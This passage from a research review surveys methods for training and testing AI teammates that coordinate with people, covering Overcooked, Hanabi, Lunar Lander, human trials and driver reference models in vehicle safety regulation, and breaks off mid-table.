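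The recorded games can come from simulated agents, people or both. To make the partners more humanlike, Liang and colleagues first trained the model on simulated games and then adjusted it with a small number of human games. They also encoded the human games, averaged the codes, and drew new partners from near that average.

They tested the method with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a new, harder kitchen, where the cooks could make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. In the new kitchen, the best agent trained directly with a simulated population scored 64. An agent trained with partners from the generative model, which had learned from the same population, scored 88. The version that drew partners from around the human average did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest earlier methods by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the new kitchen.

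The model can combine strategies from its data but can't produce one that is missing from it. One of the simulated populations never learned to make tomato soup. The AI cook trained with partners from a model of that population didn't learn to make it either, and did badly with people.

### The dispute over human data

Strouse and colleagues argue that developers don't need human data, which is expensive to collect and can raise privacy concerns. In their trial, the agent trained without it did better than the clone-trained cook. But Liang and colleagues found that in their harder kitchen, the clone-trained cook did better than every earlier method that used only simulated partners, including fictitious co-play.

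Fictitious co-play may have won because its rival trained with a poor clone. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and split them between the practice clone and the test clone, so each learned from the equivalent of two and a half games. Carroll and colleagues' clones each learned from about eight, and Liang and colleagues assumed a data set of 20 to 50 recordings.

Differences between the kitchens may also explain part of the conflict. In a simple kitchen, 32 separate training runs could produce most of the strategies people use. With two recipes and several ways to share the work, a simulated population is more likely to miss a common human strategy that a few recordings of people would contain. None of these trials varied the number of human games while keeping the kitchen and the method the same, so they can't separate the two explanations.

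Human data could also help AI teammates learn about goals that people have but the Overcooked score doesn't measure. The simulated partners all play for points because the developers set that goal. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners when the reward doesn't match how people approach the task. If real cooks also care about keeping the counter clear, an AI cook won't learn to expect that by practicing with agents rewarded only for soup.

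Liang and colleagues' best agent combined the two approaches. Strouse and colleagues had also suggested combining varied partners with human-like play, and cited earlier work in which agents that practiced with several clones were more robust than agents that practiced with one.

### Unfamiliar situations or unfamiliar people

Carroll and colleagues suggested another explanation for their original result. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so it leads the AI cook into a wider range of situations. Perhaps that variety explains the result, rather than any resemblance between the clone and a person.

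They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Training in a population should also make an agent more robust, but it hadn't helped. And planners that expected a perfect partner still did badly with the test clone, even though a planner can work out a new plan in any situation. They conceded, however, that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and proposed training a single agent on many different kitchens.

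In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) directly tested the role of unfamiliar situations. They used cross-play, which scores an agent with artificial partners it did not train with. An agent that scores well with a copy of itself but badly in cross-play has learned behaviour that works only with partners like itself.

A small guessing game shows how this can happen without real disagreement between the players. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each press lights a numbered bulb, and whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal. The other player could learn this rule and guess the animal correctly with any partner. But after self-play it has seen only the few bulbs that its usual partner lights, so it fails when a new partner presses a different button.

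To see how much of the trouble in Overcooked came from unfamiliar situations, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents for each kitchen. From time to time they had the agents play one another and saved every tenth situation. Each agent then continued training with copies of itself, starting its games from the saved situations. The agents never trained with one another, so they could not develop shared habits.

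| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | Ordinary self-play: in cross-play | With saved situations: with a copy | With saved situations: in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

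In the three kitchens where cross-play had been a problem, the extra situations greatly raised the scores. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from unfamiliar situations, and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of coordination. This explanation fits Forced Coordination, where the gap between the two kinds of score almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring, the gap only shrank from 118 points to 71, so something besides unfamiliar situations was also causing failures.

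These results make Carroll and colleagues' alternative explanation more plausible than they thought. Their argument against it from population training now looks weak, because a population of three has little variety at the start and, as Strouse and colleagues point out, agents that train together tend to become alike. Their argument from planning is stronger, because a planner doesn't depend on having practised in a situation, so its losses must have come from misjudging its partner.

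Gessler and colleagues' experiment also had no human players; all the partners were self-play agents, which are fast and purposeful. An AI cook that can cope with any situation these agents create might still wait for a person to fetch a dish when that person has stopped to think.

Training in varied situations is also not enough when partners have to communicate. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which each cook sees only the nearby squares and sometimes only one of them can see the recipe. In one kitchen, agents trained with saved situations averaged 161 points when paired with a copy of themselves and −55 when paired with one another. Scores could be negative because serving the wrong soup lost points. The agents had invented signals that meant nothing to a new partner, such as putting a certain ingredient on the counter.

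### Training across many kitchens

In 2025, Jha and colleagues ran something close to the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Jha and colleagues found that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens was enough to produce an agent that worked well with people.

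Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with many partners in many kitchens. The partners were copies of six other agents, which were trained by self-play across generated kitchens and saved at early, middle and late stages. The new agent also had to predict the next situation at every step. Since that situation depends partly on what the partner does, this training encourages the agent to anticipate its partner.

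In a trial with 73 people, the resulting agent scored higher than five alternatives, including fictitious co-play and Jha and colleagues' method. The new agent had never trained in the two kitchens used in the trial, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, although most of the alternatives had. Participants also rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating.

The agent seems to have learned to judge how skilled its partner is. The researchers could read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal activity, and the estimate loosely matched people's own accounts of their experience with the game. In one situation with two pots, the agent chose the nearer pot if its partner was well trained. With a less trained partner, it was more likely to finish filling the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

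This is strong evidence that an agent can become a good partner without human data. It doesn't settle whether human data would make the agent better still, because none of the agents in the trial had trained with any. The trial didn't compare them with Liang and colleagues' human-adjusted agent, even though the two papers share authors.

Training across many environments didn't remove private habits either. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many different goal positions handled new positions well but lost points with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent.

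### Human proxies for a card game

Private habits are an even bigger problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order. The best possible score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a meaning no person would guess.

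Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2), built human proxies as standard test partners for this game. Players take turns, so the challenge tests coordination without the time pressure of a busy kitchen, but the method for building the proxies could apply to faster tasks.

The researchers started by training models, called clones, to imitate human players, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a Hanabi website. Even with so much data, the clones played badly in unfamiliar situations. When they played with each other, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and in 66% to 76% of three-player games.

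The second step was reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the clone:

training loss = (1 − λ) × game loss + λ × divergence from the clone

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the closer the proxy stays to the recorded players' behavior and the less it plays for points. Training without the penalty produced agents that were weak, incompatible with people, or both. Adding the penalty reduced the share of games that ended with a score of zero to below 0.4%.

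Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people:

- **Playing with the clones.** The proxies scored well with the original clones in most games, which suggests that they had kept the human conventions. When a team failed, it usually failed completely.
- **Predicting human moves.** On games outside the training data, both two-player proxies predicted 63% of moves. The clones they came from had predicted 66% and 71%.
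- **Matching human habits.** People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the two-player proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

The extra skill therefore made the proxies slightly less accurate. Matching averages are also fairly weak evidence, because a proxy can give as many hints as people do but at the wrong moments. The recorded players followed a shared set of conventions and averaged over 23 points in the games the researchers released, so the proxies resemble committed enthusiasts more than newcomers. The researchers had not yet tested the proxies directly by having people play with them and with other people.

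The challenge adds to the dispute over human data because it gives competitors only 1,858 of the two-player human games. Off-belief learning, the best of the initial entries, averaged 21.04 points with the proxies. It uses no human data and is designed to keep agents from relying on private conventions. An agent trained as the best response to a clone of the released games averaged 19.41, fictitious co-play 14.01, and the clone itself 2.12.

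With all the human games, however, the score of the best response to a clone rose to 22.59. This suggests a good method that uses no human data can do better than training with a small set of human games, but worse than training with a large one. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the large data set, because the proxies were trained on the same games as the clone, and real players would be less familiar to the agent.

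Fictitious co-play's poor result also shows that a variety of training partners is not always enough. Its 36 agents, each saved at four stages, had presumably developed 36 private codes, and nothing made any of those codes resemble people's conventions. Two cooks can often work around each other's habits by watching, but a Hanabi player who misreads a hint may lose a card the team needs.

### Partners with human limits

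Developers can give artificial partners some of the limits that make people slow and imprecise, instead of copying people's choices or relying on random variety. This requires measurements of human reaction and perception, but no recordings of people doing the task. The Boltzmann policy distribution also needs no recordings, but it models human error in the choice of policy.

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), Simmons, De Ath and Everson tried this in Lunar Lander, a game in which a small spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. The AI agent fired the main engine and its partner fired the side thrusters, so neither could land the craft alone or take over the other's job.

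The partners had several limits, with average values that differed from one partner to the next:

| Limit | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Processing delay | 80–110 ms | The partner sees the craft as it was a moment ago |
| Movement delay | 60–80 ms | A chosen action takes time to reach the controls |
| Recovery period | 120–150 ms | After starting an action, the partner must wait before starting another |
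| Shortest press | 80 ms | The partner can't tap the controls faster than a person |
| Threshold for speed | 7–11% of the last speed noticed | Smaller changes go unseen |
| Threshold for tilt | Based on a fraction of 4.5–8% | Small tilts go unseen, though less often when the craft is nearly upright |

The delays also varied from action to action, with occasional long ones to represent lapses of attention. The perceptual thresholds follow Weber's law, which says that people notice a change only if it is large enough relative to what they are already seeing. If a partner has a 10% threshold and last noticed a speed of 0.5 in the game's units, it won't notice a change until the speed differs from that by 0.05. Because the comparison is with the last speed it noticed, the partner eventually notices a slow drift too.

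Each partner learned to play the whole game under its own set of limits, so it had to find a way of flying that worked despite them. Simmons and colleagues then froze 45 such partners and trained the AI agent with them.

#### How closely they resembled people

To compare the partners with people, the researchers had 20 colleagues who were new to the game fly ten landings each, alone. The constrained partners flew the same ten, as did 45 agents without any limits. The researchers described each player's style with 22 features, such as the length of key presses and the speed at touchdown, and measured the distance between groups X and Y as

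distance = 2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

The first term is the average difference between a member of one group and a member of the other. The other terms subtract the average differences within each group, so a varied group doesn't seem distant just because it is varied.

The constrained partners had a distance of 4.12 from people, compared with 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. When the researchers repeatedly split the 20 people into random halves, the halves were 1.19 apart on average, with 95% of the splits between 0.57 and 3.03. The constraints made the agents more like people, but 4.12 is still above the range found between halves of the human group.

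The constrained partners were closer to people on 15 of the 22 features, and the match was uneven:

| Feature (average) | People | Constrained partners | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time with no thruster firing | 45% | 31% | 45% |
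| Delay before correcting a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

People spent more time doing nothing and took more than twice as long to correct a tilt. They also favoured one side more than either group of agents did. The constrained partners corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds on average. Their processing and movement delays add up to at least 140 milliseconds, so they must often have acted before the tilt was large enough to count. They could do this because the limits left one signal unchanged, the craft's rate of turn, which an agent can use to predict the tilt.

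The constrained partners also differed from one another much less than people did, with a standard deviation in scores of 50 points compared with 211. Some people landed reliably and others mostly crashed. Reaction times and eyesight apparently explain little of that spread, which fits Sibert and Rahman's finding in Tetris that slowing down a capable player doesn't turn it into a novice.

#### How the trained agents compared

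Simmons and colleagues then compared their agent with three alternatives. One had trained with a population of other agents, one with an adapted form of fictitious co-play, and one with a single partner that learned alongside it. They trained ten versions of each and paired every version with 15 unfamiliar partners of each of the four kinds, for 96,000 games in all.

| AI agent trained with | Score with new partners of the same kind | Score with the three other kinds | Average over all four kinds |
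|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | 250.8 |
| A population of agents | 277.9 | 242.9 | 251.7 |
| Fictitious co-play partners | 280.1 | 232.6 | 244.4 |
| One partner learning alongside | 242.7 | 222.7 | 227.7 |

Only the agent trained with constrained partners did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with the kind it trained with. Simmons and colleagues present this as a sign that this agent depends less on how its partners were made. But constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to work with, and that alone could produce the pattern. Suppose all four agents scored 190 with constrained partners and 270 with every other kind. The agent trained with constrained partners would score 80 points higher with unfamiliar kinds, and each of the others would score about 27 points lower on average, even though all four were equally good.

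The researchers acknowledge the problem and offer a fairer comparison, using only kinds of partners that neither agent had trained with. In this comparison, their agent scored 4.5 points below the population-trained agent and 4.0 above the fictitious co-play agent, and both differences could easily be chance. It scored 27.5 points above the agent that had learned alongside a single partner. Practice with slow, imprecise partners therefore didn't make the agent worse with capable ones, but it gave no general advantage over the best alternatives.

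When paired with the constrained partners, the agent beat fictitious co-play by 20.8 points, though the uncertainty range runs from almost zero to 43.7. Its 10.5-point lead over the population-trained agent could be due to chance. The agent's advantage was modest even though it had practised with partners of this kind.

#### Whether cross-play predicts work with people

Developers use cross-play because it is cheap and repeatable, but its value depends on whether it ranks agents the same way tests with people do. In Strouse and colleagues' work, the two agreed at least on the best method, as fictitious co-play came first with both artificial partners and people. Liang and colleagues were more cautious and chose not to score clone-trained agents with a cloned partner, because such agents can exploit the similarity between the training and test clones.

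An October 2026 paper by Simmons and colleagues describes a planned trial that would test this for Lunar Lander. A hundred people will fly alone, then play 20 games with each of the four kinds of agent, in random order. The trial will use ten separately trained versions of each kind, so that one lucky training run can't decide the result. The researchers will then compare how the agents rank when paired with people to how they rank in cross-play, a check that they say researchers rarely make.

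## Trials of AI teammates with live human partners

A trial with people can show how an agent copes when its partner changes approach during a game, and whether the agent's actions cause the change. Several recent trials tested the same agents with both artificial partners and people, so they also give early evidence on whether the same agent does best with both.

### Partners who change during a game

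A cook who has been chopping may start serving halfway through a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* introduces TALENTS, an agent that re-estimates its partner's strategy after every action. The method has four steps:

1. A generative model similar to GAMMA's compresses recorded games between simulated cooks into codes for their styles, and a clustering algorithm sorts the codes into strategy types.
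2. The agent trains with partners generated from each type. It receives the partner's type as an input, so it can learn a separate response to each.
3. In a live game, the agent compares how likely each type was to take the action the partner has just taken, and gives more weight to the types that made it likely.
4. The agent then spreads a fixed share of the total weight equally over all the types, and plays its response to the type with the most weight.

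The fourth step, which spreads some of the weight equally across the types, helps the agent detect when its partner switches type. Suppose there are two types, choppers and servers, and each action is four times as likely from one as from the other. Without the fourth step, ten actions typical of a chopper would leave the server type with a weight of about one in a million. If the partner then started serving, it would take eleven actions for the server type to have more weight than the chopper type. If the agent spreads 10% of the weight equally after each action, the server type never falls below 5%, and two actions are enough. When the researchers swapped a simulated partner for a different one halfway through a game, a version without this step failed to update and scored less in the second half.

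They then recruited 119 people online. Each person played in one of three kitchens, for four minutes with each of three agents: TALENTS, GAMMA, and an agent trained directly with the same simulated population. The game allowed ten steps per second, but people act only three or four times a second, so the researchers slowed the agents to match. They acknowledge that this may have harmed the agents' long-term planning.

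Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative. Participants also trusted TALENTS more than the directly trained agent and found the teamwork more fluent. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks, which, judging from the reported statistics, left about 85 people for the scores and just over 60 for the ratings. The GAMMA agent in this trial had learned only from simulated cooks, so the trial does not settle the dispute over human data.

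TALENTS can follow a change in its partner's strategy, but its training partners don't learn from what it does. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) train an agent to work with partners who adapt to it. In their cooking task, two cooks have to agree on one of three recipes without talking, and each recipe needs an ingredient from each cook.

Training proceeds in levels. Level-0 partners follow simple hand-written policies and ignore the other cook. A level-1 agent practises with several of these partners and learns to let its partner pick a recipe, then follow. The final agent, at level 2, practises with level-1 agents that have fixed policies. Because those partners tend to wait, it learns to go first. In simulation, it committed to a recipe before its partner in about 80% of episodes, and when it led, the partner adopted its recipe 84% of the time. Agents trained only with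 level-0 partners committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes, and the two cooks often waited for each other.

Twenty-five people then played ten short episodes with the level-2 agent and ten with PACE, an earlier agent that earns extra reward in training for identifying its partner. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes with the level-2 agent and 52.0% with PACE. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Participants also felt less rushed with the level-2 agent.

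Within each round of five episodes, the delivery rate rose with the level-2 agent and stayed flat with PACE. Biswas and colleagues attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person, but the person could equally have learned that the agent always picks first and begun to follow it. Either change would improve the team's performance, but only the first would mean that the agent got better at predicting what the person would do.

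### Whether proxies and people picked the same winner

In the NestRL trial, results with people were close to those with artificial partners. With new level-1 agents, the level-2 agent had succeeded in 82% of episodes and PACE in 56%. However, the two agents had different partners, because each played with level-1 agents built on its own design. When the researchers trained PACE with the same nested method, its success rate rose to 83%, and two other designs reached 87% and 92%. None of these retrained agents played with people. The trial is therefore better evidence for training with adaptive partners than for the particular agent that won.

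A more direct check comes from Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, who ran the same seven methods with cloned human proxies and with 40 people. Their own method produces varied practice partners by making parts of the game unattractive. A partner in training loses points for coming close to a chosen situation:

reward = usual reward − α × Σ 1 / (distance to a blocked situation + a small constant)

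The number α sets the size of the penalty. If the blocked situation is standing in the short corridor, the partner learns to carry soup the long way round, and the main agent learns to work with a partner that does this. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner, so the method gradually chooses such situations less often. The main agent practises partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself. It never learns which situations are blocked, so it has to respond to what its partner does.

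Each participant played 35 one-minute games, one for each combination of seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which agent was which. State blocking ranked first in all five kitchens, with both the clones and people. It also led to the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for coordination.

This is good evidence that clones can identify a clear winner in a small kitchen, but agreement on first place doesn't mean they would rank the other six methods correctly. Kang and colleagues also tuned two settings of their method separately for each kitchen, which may explain some of its lead.

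The TALENTS results show that the agent with the best overall record can still do worse in a particular kitchen. With simulated partners, TALENTS scored highest in most kitchens, but in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a dish alone, it averaged 57 points and the directly trained agent averaged 79. The researchers pooled the human scores over Forced Coordination and two other kitchens, and the pooled result would look much the same whether or not TALENTS also trailed in Forced Coordination with human partners.

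In each of these trials, the researchers' own method performed best. Researchers are less likely to publish a trial in which a method succeeds in simulation and then fails with people, so published trials may overstate how often simulations and human trials agree.

### Teams of three, and language models as stand-ins

An agent that shares the kitchen with two people also has to fit in with whatever they have worked out between themselves. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) tested an agent with one and with two human partners. Their method, influence-based steering, first trains a pool of simulated teams. A cook in these teams earns a bonus when its action makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, such as by putting an onion where the next cook can reach it.

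The method then trains a network to recognise which teams in the pool the current game resembles. The quality of the current teamwork is a weighted average:

Q = Σ p(m) × S(m)

Here p(m) is the estimated resemblance to team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a game looks 70% like a poor team with a score of 0.2 and 30% like a good one with a score of 0.9, so Q is 0.41. If the percentages swap over the next few steps, Q rises to 0.69, and the agent gets a bonus proportional to the 0.28 rise. The agent so learns to move a team towards patterns that have worked before.

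Ten people played with the agents individually, and another 20 played in pairs. Each person or pair worked in three kitchens with three agents, one trained by influence-based steering, one by GAMMA, and one by MEP, which rewards simulated practice partners for differing from one another. The steering agent did significantly better in four of the twelve comparisons. With one human partner, it beat both alternatives in Pipeline, a kitchen where cooks must pass ingredients along a chain. With two human partners, it beat both in Forced Coordination, scoring 479 to MEP's 435 and GAMMA's 423. Ten teams of each size are too few to rule out modest differences in the other kitchens.

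The game waited at every step until each player had chosen an action, so there was no time pressure and the agents could not win through speed. The result is therefore weak evidence about situations where a cook has one second to get out of the way.

Before the human trial, Sheng and Paleja had used a language model, GPT-5-mini, as a stand-in for human partners. The model received the rules of the game and one of three personalities (agreeable, extraverted or neurotic), and then chose every movement itself. Steering came first on average with these partners, as it did in the kitchens where the results with people were clear. But the language model greatly exaggerated the benefit in Pipeline, where the advantage of steering over MEP was:

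| Team in the Pipeline kitchen | With simulated agents | With language-model partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 16.5% | 106.8% | 15.9% |
| Three players | 17.1% | 75.8% | No clear difference |

For two players, ordinary simulated agents came much closer to the human result. The other two agents, GAMMA and MEP, also ranked differently with the language model than with people. GAMMA averaged 159 points to MEP's 134 across all the language-model games, but with people it scored below MEP in both of the kitchens where steering clearly won. This comparison is rough because the language-model scores are averages over kitchens, team sizes and personalities.

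A personality prompt changes how boldly or cautiously the model acts. The researchers used it to vary the partners in a controlled way and didn't fit it to any human recordings. These language-model partners may be useful for finding agents that fail when a partner behaves in unfamiliar ways, but the results give little reason to trust their estimates of how large an improvement is.

### Who goes first

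In traffic, people settle many conflicts without speaking because they share expectations about who should give way. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied these expectations in a game where one player controls a car and the other controls a pedestrian at a crossing. Each player can only speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose some while changing speed. The first to cross gains 50 points. If they collide, the driver ends up with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

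Ninety-six people played 3,456 of these games with one another, each lasting about six seconds. By comparing games with high and low combined scores, the researchers identified three features of good coordination:

- **The outcome becomes clear early.** A neural network estimated the chances that the driver would cross first, that the pedestrian would, or that they would collide. The researchers measured the uncertainty as −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1.58 when all three outcomes are equally likely and 0.57 when one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each. In good games it fell quickly, and in games that ended in a collision it stayed high until late.
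- **The players' priorities fit together.** One player pressed ahead while the other gave way. In bad games, both raced or both hesitated.
- **The players respect an advantage.** The player with the better starting position or speed usually went first. When neither had an advantage, it was more often the driver, who had less to lose from a collision.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions for several language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast policies to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and paired these policies with people. With the principles, the human-AI teams scored nearly four times as high as with only a description of the game, and 43% higher than the average for two people.

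A policy based on a much simpler instruction, telling the model to put avoiding collisions first, scored only slightly lower. The reported figures imply that it still beat the average for human pairs by about 28%. That average came from the original recordings, so differences in practice or in the players themselves could account for part of the gap.

Another version told the model to infer the other player's intention before acting. The model's own score was only 8% lower than with the three principles, but the combined score was 34% lower, so most of the drop was in its human partners' scores. Recording only the model's score would not have shown this.

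The researchers also trained four policies to imitate human games directly. In games between artificial players, all four scored lower than the policy based on the three principles. The one trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider selection, perhaps because it had no examples of recovering from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation can't capture the logic of human coordination. That conclusion is broad for a test of four small policies that played only with other programs, though other work on behaviour cloning has also reported failures to recover from a bad start.

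### Hints that people read as instructions

Hanabi, a card game with limited hints, gives players time to think, so it tests shared conventions much more than speed. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reanalysed 2,040 games from a 2017 study in which 228 people played with one of three AI partners. Outer gives informative hints. Intentional chooses hints to get the person to take a particular action. Full does the same, but also treats the person's hints as suggestions about what to play or discard.

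The researchers first calculated how often a play should fail if a hint means only what it literally says. Suppose the hints and the visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which could be played successfully. The literal chance of failure is then 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate. A large positive gap suggests that a partner's choice of hint carried extra information, though it doesn't prove that the player understood it.

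| Partner | Failures expected from literal meaning | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points | Failures when the person played right after a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 | 30.8% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 | 8.3% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 | 7.6% |

People played cards with similar literal risks whichever partner they had, but those plays failed about twice as often with Outer. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the whole hand, but only 43.5% of the cards they pointed at were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional. Someone who takes a hint to mean "play this card" will therefore go wrong more often with Outer.

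The difference between partners remained when Fukushima and colleagues excluded two enthusiasts who had supplied 53% of the human plays. All 22 participants who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer also had a larger gap with Full than with Outer.

An observer who knew only the games with Outer would expect almost a third of plays after a hint to fail, four times the rate with Full. People may have followed the same rule with both partners, playing the hinted card every time, with different results because the partners hinted at different cards. To predict what happens next, an observer needs to model both the person and the situations the machine creates.

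The partner may also matter when people play cards that no hint has pointed at. When two people played together, these plays failed 22% of the time, far below the 69% expected from the hints' literal meaning. With AI partners, they failed 84% of the time, above the expected 72%. People may have relied on human conventions that their AI partners didn't follow. But the human pairs came from a specialist website whose community publishes its own conventions, so the two groups differed in experience as well as in their partners.

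### Advice, blame and reliance

People also revise their behaviour between games, and not always for good reasons. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), a person commands a naval force with two AI advisers. Each game lasts up to seven minutes. Once a minute, the commander has 30 seconds to divide five aircraft between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's, while the battle continues. One adviser recommends how many aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to use for attack. The score appears at the end of the game, after several decisions have contributed to it.

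The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 people. Participants changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one. They often failed to identify the decision that had caused the loss, and tended to blame one of the advisers. As a result, they revised choices that had little to do with the loss.

A commander's next allocation after a defeat is hard to predict with most models of human behavior. A model that assumes people repeat their choices will do well after a victory but badly after a defeat. A model that assumes people correct their mistakes will also fail, because they may change something other than the mistake. An observer needs to know which adviser the commander blames, and may not be able to tell from the game record alone.

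The results are harder to interpret because the well-trained advisers appeared in the medium and hard games, while the poorly trained ones appeared only in the easy games. A change in strategy after an easy game could therefore be a response to the bad advice, the weak opponent, or both.

People also differ in how readily they accept advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles to solve with AI assistance. A key predictor of a person's behaviour was their over-reliance rate, or how often they accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong. People with high and low rates used the same kinds of assistance differently, and time pressure changed which kinds were useful.

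Suppose two cooks would both step right if left alone, and a robot mistakenly tells them to step left. One accepts wrong advice 80% of the time and the other 20%, but recordings of the cooks working without the robot wouldn't show the difference. The rate may also change after bad advice has caused a cook problems, so even a good early estimate could become outdated.

### What a team score leaves out

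The four cooking trials measured points, deliveries, collisions and ratings, but none used the accuracy of the agent's predictions about its live partner as a main measure. A team can score well for reasons other than accurate prediction. The level-2 agent in the NestRL trial picked a recipe and let its partner follow, which makes the partner's next step easier to predict without knowing that person any better. An agent could also do most of the cooking alone and have little need to predict what its partner will do.

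An agent may also predict a collision correctly and still choose a poor way to avoid it. In some cases, researchers could easily measure prediction separately. TALENTS, for example, already assigns a probability to each of its partner's possible actions, so researchers could calculate its log loss during live play and compare calm moments with hurried ones.

The sessions were also short. Participants spent four minutes with each agent in the TALENTS trial and five minutes in total with each method in the state-blocking trial. That is reasonable for testing zero-shot coordination, but such short sessions provide much less evidence about a cook and a robot who share a kitchen for months and form habits around each other. Most of these trials varied the order of the agents, which keeps practice from favouring one agent, but comparing average scores then does not show how each person's behaviour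 changed with experience.

The participants and the stakes were also unusual. The TALENTS study recruited people through online platforms and offered a bonus of up to $3 for good performance, and everyone in the naval experiment identified as a video game player. The worst outcome in any of these games was a low score. People who know that a collision will only lose them points may take risks they would avoid around a real pan of hot oil, and they may react more calmly when something goes wrong.

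## Human driver models as the yardstick in vehicle safety tests

A self-driving car can't avoid every collision, because another driver may swerve into its path too late for any car to stop. Regulators therefore need a way to decide which collisions it should have avoided. Counting crashes on public roads, the most direct test, would take too long. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a car would have to travel 6.62 billion kilometres to show that it was about twice as good as human drivers in Germany, judged by fatal accidents. Driving that far in an unproven car would also endanger other people.

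UN Regulation 157 uses a human driver as the standard for automated lane keeping systems, which can drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h but may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. According to the 2021 text on the legal site Lexploria, where no more specific rule applies, the system must limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. If such a driver could have prevented a collision, the system must prevent it too. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which publishes the regulation, expects automated systems to avoid some collisions that people can't, but the human standard is the minimum.

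Nobody can put a real driver through thousands of near-collisions, so testers simulate the driver with a reference model. They choose realistic ranges of speeds, gaps and sideways movements, run the model through many combinations, and record which ones end in a crash. They then test the automated car in the same situations. The regulation describes three types of situation: a car from the next lane cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stopped vehicle, or the car ahead suddenly brakes. It offers two driver models, both of which can brake but not steer, as guidance for separating preventable collisions from unpreventable ones.

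### The fixed-delay model

The regulation's "performance model 1" handles a cut-in as follows:

1. It ignores the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander by about that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, a total delay of 1.15 seconds.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
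4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, a hard emergency stop.

The model comes from Japan. Wang and colleagues explain that researchers there set its parameters using results from emergency stops by trained drivers. Trained drivers who know they are in a braking experiment may well react faster than ordinary drivers. The model's main weakness, though, is that its delay stays the same however quickly the other car moves across.

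If the other car moves sideways at a steady u metres per second, the distance it has covered when the model starts braking is at least

0.375 + 1.15u metres

Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car, which is 1.8 metres wide, starts in the middle of its lane. Its nearer side is then 0.85 metres from the lane marking.

| Sideways speed | Time until braking starts | Sideways movement by then | Distance past the lane marking |
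|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.90 s | 0.95 m | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.53 s | 1.53 m | 0.68 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.40 s | 2.10 m | 1.25 m |

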